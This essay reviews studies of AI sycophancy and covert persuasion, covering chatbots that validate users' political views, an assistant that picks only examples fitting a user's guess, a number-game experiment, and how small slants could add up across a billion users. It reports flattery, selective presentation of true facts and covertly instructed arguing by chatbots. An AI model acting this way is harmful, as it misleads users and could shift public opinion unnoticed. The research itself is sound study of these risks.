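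Neither writing study resembles months of ordinary use. Participants spent the whole task on one issue and answered the survey soon afterwards. The pilot on social media shows how far an opinion can move back toward its starting point in nine weeks.

### How agreement can harden a view

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on chatbot agreement with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their opinion, one that questioned it or one with no special instructions. A comparison group talked to GPT-4o about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

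*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while a disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity. Its default responses may have been closer to neutral on political questions than on the personal conflicts in which ordinary assistants readily took the user's side.

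Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, although both had been told to favour one side. They seem to have judged bias partly by how far a chatbot's views were from their own, as people who co-wrote with GPT-3 did. This makes the trial of covert arguing less reassuring. Users in that trial became a little warier of a chatbot that contradicted them, but if a chatbot slants its facts towards what users already think, they may never become suspicious, and the company would receive no complaints to deter it.

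The third experiment separated facts from validation. Among chatbots that supplied facts, the sycophantic ones left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable ones did. Chatbots that only validated or challenged people produced no such difference, but enjoyment depended on validation. An assistant might therefore keep most of the pleasure without making a user's opinion more extreme if it acknowledged their view warmly and presented facts from both sides, though the experiment did not test that combination.

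Other researchers have not found the same hardening. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots instructed to strengthen people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration failed to do so. The conversations left people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days. In the three-week trial of personal advice, people who used a sycophantic assistant were not clearly more certain than those who used a neutral one.

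*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared people who did and did not consult a chatbot across 30 tasks, including support for public policies. Although the ordinary chatbot favoured the user's initial leaning, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those without a chatbot. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had expected AI advice to drive people apart. Even slanted advice can apparently raise points that a person had not considered.

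The effect of agreement also depends on who seems to be agreeing. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to chatbots that appeared to belong to their own party or the opposing one. When a chatbot from the opposing party agreed with them, they felt warmer towards that party. Most commercial assistants do not claim to belong to a party, so their agreement may not have this benefit.

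### How true examples can mislead

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how sycophancy could make a careful reasoner overconfident without a single false statement. They assume that the assistant chooses examples to fit the user's guess, and that the user takes them for a fair sample. A careful reasoner then updates on each example as follows:

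new odds = old odds × (chance of the example if the guess is right / chance if it is wrong)

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a local newspaper criticises the mayor in every article about the council or in only half of them. The true figure is half. The reader asks an assistant for examples, and it supplies only critical articles. If the reader treats these as a random sample, each one doubles the odds that every article is critical, because a random article would then be certain to criticise the mayor, rather than having a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The reader's confidence that every article is critical rises from 50 per cent to 67 per cent after one example, 89 per cent after three and 97 per cent after five.

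Every article is genuine and the arithmetic is correct, but the reader has mistaken selected articles for a random sample. In a random sample, about half the articles would be uncritical, and any one of them would disprove the guess.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such reasoners makes no progress on average. In a group of 400 readers, say, half guess "every article" and half guess "half the articles". Each sees one article chosen to fit their guess. The 200 who guessed "every article" all see a critical one. The other 200 expect a mixture, so 100 of them see a critical article and 100 see an uncritical one. The 300 readers who saw criticism now give "every article" a 67 per cent chance, and the remaining 100 rule it out. The average is still 50 per cent. If the articles had been chosen at random, 200 readers would have seen an uncritical one, and the average would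 have fallen to 33 per cent, which is closer to the truth.

The argument depends on the user not accounting for how the assistant selects articles. A reader who knows that it always picks critical ones learns nothing from seeing another, so the odds don't change. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that people used to flattery make roughly this correction. The evidence is that advice made choices converge more among people who used AI at least weekly.

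But expecting some flattery may not be enough protection. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another mathematical model in which even an ideal reasoner can spiral into delusion. The user shares a hunch, the assistant validates it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the assistant also validates.

### The number game

To test their analysis, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a game based on a psychology experiment from 1960. Each player saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a player might well guess that they had to rise by two. Over three rounds, players stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another set of numbers from a chatbot running GPT-5.1.

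When a player guessed "rising by two", one version of the chatbot offered sets that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10 and 12. Another offered sets that didn't fit the guess but still obeyed the rule, such as 2, 8 and 14. A third showed random even numbers regardless of the guess, and a fourth had no instructions about which numbers to choose.

| Numbers the chatbot offered | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
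|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People found the rule five times as often with random numbers as with the default chatbot. Most people given random numbers still failed, but they became much less sure of their wrong answers. With the default chatbot, nearly everyone failed and confidence rose slightly.

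A fifth version had instructions to be enthusiastic and make players feel intelligent, with no guidance on the numbers. With that version, 11.8 per cent of players found the rule, no fewer than with the default. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than praise, much as one-sided facts mattered more than validation in the experiments on gun control and abortion.

The evidence for the default chatbot's effect is strong, but the explanation is less certain. GPT-5.1 may have offered matching numbers because it treated the player's guess as a request for more of the same, rather than because of a tendency to flatter. The difference in discovery between sets that fitted the guess and sets that broke it could be due to chance. Some of the most confused players may also have dropped out, since 16 per cent of players with random numbers never gave a final confidence rating, compared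 with 2 per cent of those whose sets fitted the guess.

A single counterexample can also reveal the answer to a number game. People rarely settle their opinion of a tax that way, and they usually already have loyalties and years of other evidence. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that political beliefs could be either harder or easier to distort.

### Small effects and a billion users

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in 2026, and one per cent of that is ten million people. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports the concern that a popular model biased on one subject could affect public attitudes and, in turn, votes. Velez and colleagues likewise accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. A one-point rise in support closes a two-point gap, because the other side also loses a point. If only a third of voters used the assistant, the same shift among them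 would close a gap of about two thirds of a point.

The number of users matters because they may all receive the same slant. If 10,000 human advisers each have a bias of about three points, in random directions, their biases mostly cancel, leaving an average of around 3/√10,000, or 0.03 points. If everyone instead consults one model with a three-point bias, the average stays at three points. Switching to a competitor may not help much, since different companies' models give similar answers.

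The covert chatbot argued against each person's own view, so in general use it would have moved supporters and opponents in opposite directions and would not have had this effect. A company trying to win a vote would push everyone the same way, but the trial does not show how far the chatbot could have moved people who already agreed with it.

Sycophancy's effects on people with opposing views also largely cancel out in the average, but they can still widen disagreement. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, examines how the assistants adopt each user's political framing. However, Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that AI tends to draw people towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. This effect would add up across users and bring their views closer together, which is welcome where the consensus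 is right.

How much effects build up over time depends on how fast they fade. In the pilot on social media, about a sixth of the remaining effect disappeared each week. If that held generally and each week's conversations added the same amount, the total would level off at six times one week's effect, so a weekly effect of 0.02 standard deviations would build to 0.12. The surveys during the main trial showed no clear growth over the eight weeks, but they could easily have missed a change that small.

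Assistants' newer features could slow the fading. *Playing with the dials of belief* argues that memory lets themes recur and develop across sessions, and that a stable persona makes the assistant's voice feel reliable. For example, an assistant with memory can return to a complaint about immigration that a user made last month, which an advertisement cannot do.

An assistant would still have few chances to shift most users' political opinions. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and politics, public policy or social issues in about 5.75 per cent. At those rates, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year on political or social matters, and two or three on elections. Most of these conversations probably involve the most politically engaged people, whose opinions are usually the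 hardest to change.

### A personality over several years

None of these studies tested the personality of a commercial assistant over years of ordinary use. In the longest trial, a short instruction gave the assistant a covert view on one policy, and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. A commercial assistant's leanings come from training and can affect which facts it mentions on many subjects, including ones that don't seem political. Training can also make a model more persuasive than instructions alone can.

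An assistant's manner may even change beliefs that the assistant never argues for. For example, using a relationship-seeking assistant for a month made people more inclined to think that AI is conscious. Political experiments that vary only the arguments would not detect this kind of effect.

A longer test would be hard to run because the personalities of commercial assistants change so often. GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT for only about four months, far too short for a five-year study. People also choose their assistants, and those who prefer a blunt one may already differ in their politics from those who prefer a gentle one. A developer could avoid this self-selection by randomly assigning its own users to different personalities and surveying them for years, but it would have little commercial reason to publish a result showing that one of the personalities changed how people voted.
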